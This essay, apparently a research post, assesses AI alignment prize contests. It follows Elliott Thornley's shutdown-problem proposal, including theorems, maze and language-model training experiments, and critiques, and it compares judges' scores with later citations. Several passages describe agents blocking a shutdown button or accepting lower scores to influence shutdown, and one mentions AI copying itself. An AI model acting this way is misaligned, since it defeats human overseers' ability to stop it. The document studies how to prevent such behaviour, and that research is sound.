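A later review can use information that neither panel had. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, holds a yearly review to find the posts that have best stood the test of time, and features about fifty of them prominently. Posts have to wait to become eligible. The AI Alignment Awards results came out in July 2023, and the forum's notice on them gave the end of 2024 as the earliest date for review. The notice also suggested that prediction markets on the review's outcome might give writers better incentives.

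A contest could use the same delay and award some of its prize money afterwards. If AI Alignment Awards had held back a fifth of the roughly $66,000 it paid, it would have had about $13,000 to award two years later to any entry, including those it had rejected. It would have had to keep those entries and get permission to publish them. The results post links to the winners' full submissions but gives only names for the honourable mentions and does not describe the other hundred or so entries, so nobody outside the contest can use it to check whether the judges rejected something important.

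### What became of Thornley's proposal

The winners' later work is easier to follow. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize in AI Alignment Awards, $16,000, and has worked on the idea in his entry ever since. He later published a shorter, updated explanation of the proposal in a forum post, *The Shutdown Problem*.

The idea depends on what Thornley calls preferential gaps. For example, someone may have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, even after the accountant's salary rises slightly. An agent without such gaps will usually care when it is shut down. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life and a long life in which it earns $1. Since it prefers a long life with $2 to a long life with $1, it must also prefer the long life with $2 to the short life, so it has a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between lives of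 the same length.

Thornley illustrates the benefit with an agent that can block its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early, and it earns 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Blocking the button cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10% but reduces the agent's earnings by 1 in either case, to 0 if shutdown comes early and 2 if it comes late. An ordinary agent blocks the button because doing so raises its expected earnings from 1.2 to 1.8. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because blocking it would mean earning less whether shutdown comes early or late.

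John Wentworth, one of the contest's judges, and David Lorell objected that preferential gaps can lead agents to harm themselves. An agent with no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A, might swap A for B and then B for the worse A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which came out of a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, presents theorems showing that agents can have such gaps without this weakness. One simple safeguard is to refuse any option worse than one the agent has already given up.

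Thornley (2024) developed the theorems from the entry into a journal article, *The shutdown problem*. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley (2025) then set out the positive proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proved that an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length, and meets some other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

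Experiments followed. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in small mazes. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that also included Thornley, moved on to neural networks and language models. In the mazes, an agent can press a button to delay shutdown. It plays the same maze 32 times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward in each round is:

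reward = 0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen a life of this length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The agent collects coins worth *c*, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of that length. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3, a perfect long life earns 0.9 and a perfect short one earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent can't remember which length it has neglected, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

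*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports newer results from two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team trained them on 2,048 written problems, then tested them on 500 of a different kind, in which a model could accept a lower score to make a later shutdown more likely. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The trained Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would not have lowered its score, so it had partly learned to avoid a type of answer instead of weighing the loss in score. The models were choosing from a written list of options, which is very different from a powerful AI having a real chance to resist shutdown.

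### The case against the proposal

David Thorstad, the philosopher who had asked two funders for broader judging panels, argued in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that Thornley's theorems don't show that people would struggle to stop an AI on the verge of causing a catastrophe. He compared such an AI to his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when he tells it to. The theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent with some concern for people might then comply. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue for existential risk therefore has to defend a further assumption, for example that the agent would care very little about what people want.

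Thorstad also objected that the training makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the 100. Thornley's agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, and the loss grows with the number of coins on offer. Yet it gets a perfect score on the team's measure of usefulness, which compares the coins it collects only with the most it could have collected in a life of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that total coins would be closer to the usual meaning of useful. But an agent that always chose the long life would have the kind of preference they were trying to remove. Thornley argues that agents can still be useful in more realistic settings, where every action leaves some chance of each length of life.

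Maximilian Snyder's impossibility result, which won $11,000 in the same contest, shows a drawback that remains in those settings. In his example, an agent that ignores the probabilities and adds up the two pay-offs prefers action B to action A even though shutdown is 90% likely. An agent that always assumes a 50% chance of shutdown makes the same bad bet. If the designer weights the two pay-offs differently, the agent can avoid this bet or the corresponding one between C and D, but not both.

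Soares had expected Snyder's theorem to be useful for this kind of analysis. He had also asked Thornley to look more deeply at the consequences of giving up standard rules of choice, which much of the later work and criticism addresses. The entry the judges ranked highest led to proofs, experiments and specific disagreements, which is a good record for them but doesn't show that the proposal will work.

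Interest from outside Thornley's own team is harder to measure. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites the experiments by Cullen and colleagues. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem by three requirements very close to Thornley's, though this could reflect a shared approach more than his influence. Bradford Saad, one of the AI Impacts judges, wrote a post in November 2025 about using preferential gaps to stop AI from copying itself.

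### Other winners

Snyder's theorem has attracted less attention than Thornley's. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* opens with a list of theoretical work that includes Thornley's theorems but not Snyder's. This may reflect where the two results appeared more than their value, since a contest entry is easier to overlook than a journal article.

Ethan Perez's team won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other models. Researchers have continued to work on automated testing, and in 2025 a group that included Samuel Bowman released Bloom, an open-source tool for it. But AI companies have their own reasons to want such tools, so this later work is weak evidence that the judges chose well.

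Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The institute has since found that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Their low estimates of AI risk were a large part of the challenge, which now looks somewhat weaker. The prize-winning essay on financial markets is harder to test because it allowed that the markets might be wrong, and rapid AI progress would be compatible with that.

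Thane Ruthenis's record is a different kind of evidence. He won prizes from three panels: the Alignment Research Center's in 2022, AI Alignment Awards' in 2023 and AI Impacts' in 2024. If the contests had awarded their main prizes at random, someone with one entry in each would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of winning all three. Even with 50 such entrants, the chance that any of them won all three would have been only about 2%. The judges were probably responding to something real in his work, but it may have been a style they all liked.

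### Why success after a prize proves little

A prize can help cause the success that later seems to justify it. Winners get money, readers and a line on their CV, while rejected entrants may drop an equally good idea. Thornley also had other support. According to his University of Oxford staff profile (*Elliott Thornley*), he finished his doctorate in 2022, held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and started a research post at Oxford the same year. He might have written the same papers without the $16,000. Similarly, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Forecasting Research Institute's future research before it gave the Institute a prize.

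A winner's later career can also have little to do with the entry. Victoria Krakovna was one of three people who shared an ELK prize in 2022. The following year, she and Janos Kramar published a theorem about when trained agents will avoid shutdown, which Thorstad counts among the most prominent formal arguments on the subject. The theorem is some evidence of her ability, but it doesn't show whether her ELK proposal deserved its prize.

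A fairer test would compare people who barely won with people who barely lost. If an organiser draws lots to choose winners among entries near the cut-off, the two groups differ only by luck, so any later gap between them is the effect of the prize. The organiser could then discount that effect when using winners' later success to check the awards. One contest would have too few such entries to show much, so several organisers would have to combine their records.

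### Do judges' scores predict impact?

Academic reviewers judge far more entries, and researchers can later count each paper's citations. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Seven years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

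Wang's comparison of average scores with lone supporters also found that the rejected papers with the highest average scores later did better in citations, by just under eight percentile points. An advantage of that size helps an organiser who is choosing hundreds of papers, but it gives little reason to think that the first-place essay will matter more than the third-place one.

Citations are a poor measure of the value of alignment research. Thorstad's criticism adds to Thornley's citation count even though it disputes what the theorems show and whether the training is worthwhile. A paper about testing language models can also get more citations than one about decision theory simply because more people work on language models. An argument might persuade a company to abandon a dangerous method without ever being cited. Work that makes AI more capable and more dangerous could also be cited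 thousands of times.

Organisers can ask more useful questions in a later review if they prepare for it when they make the awards. For each winner and a few rejected finalists, the judges could write down what they expect to happen within two years and what would change their minds. Richard Ngo came close to this when he wrote that Elliot Nelson's shutdown proposal would probably need methods for finding out what a powerful model believes. Two years after the awards, someone outside the panel could check whether such methods exist, whether anyone has built on the entry or found a fatal flaw in it, and whether the funder has made a different decision because of it. At two hours per entry, reviewing six winners and six rejected finalists would take 24 hours.
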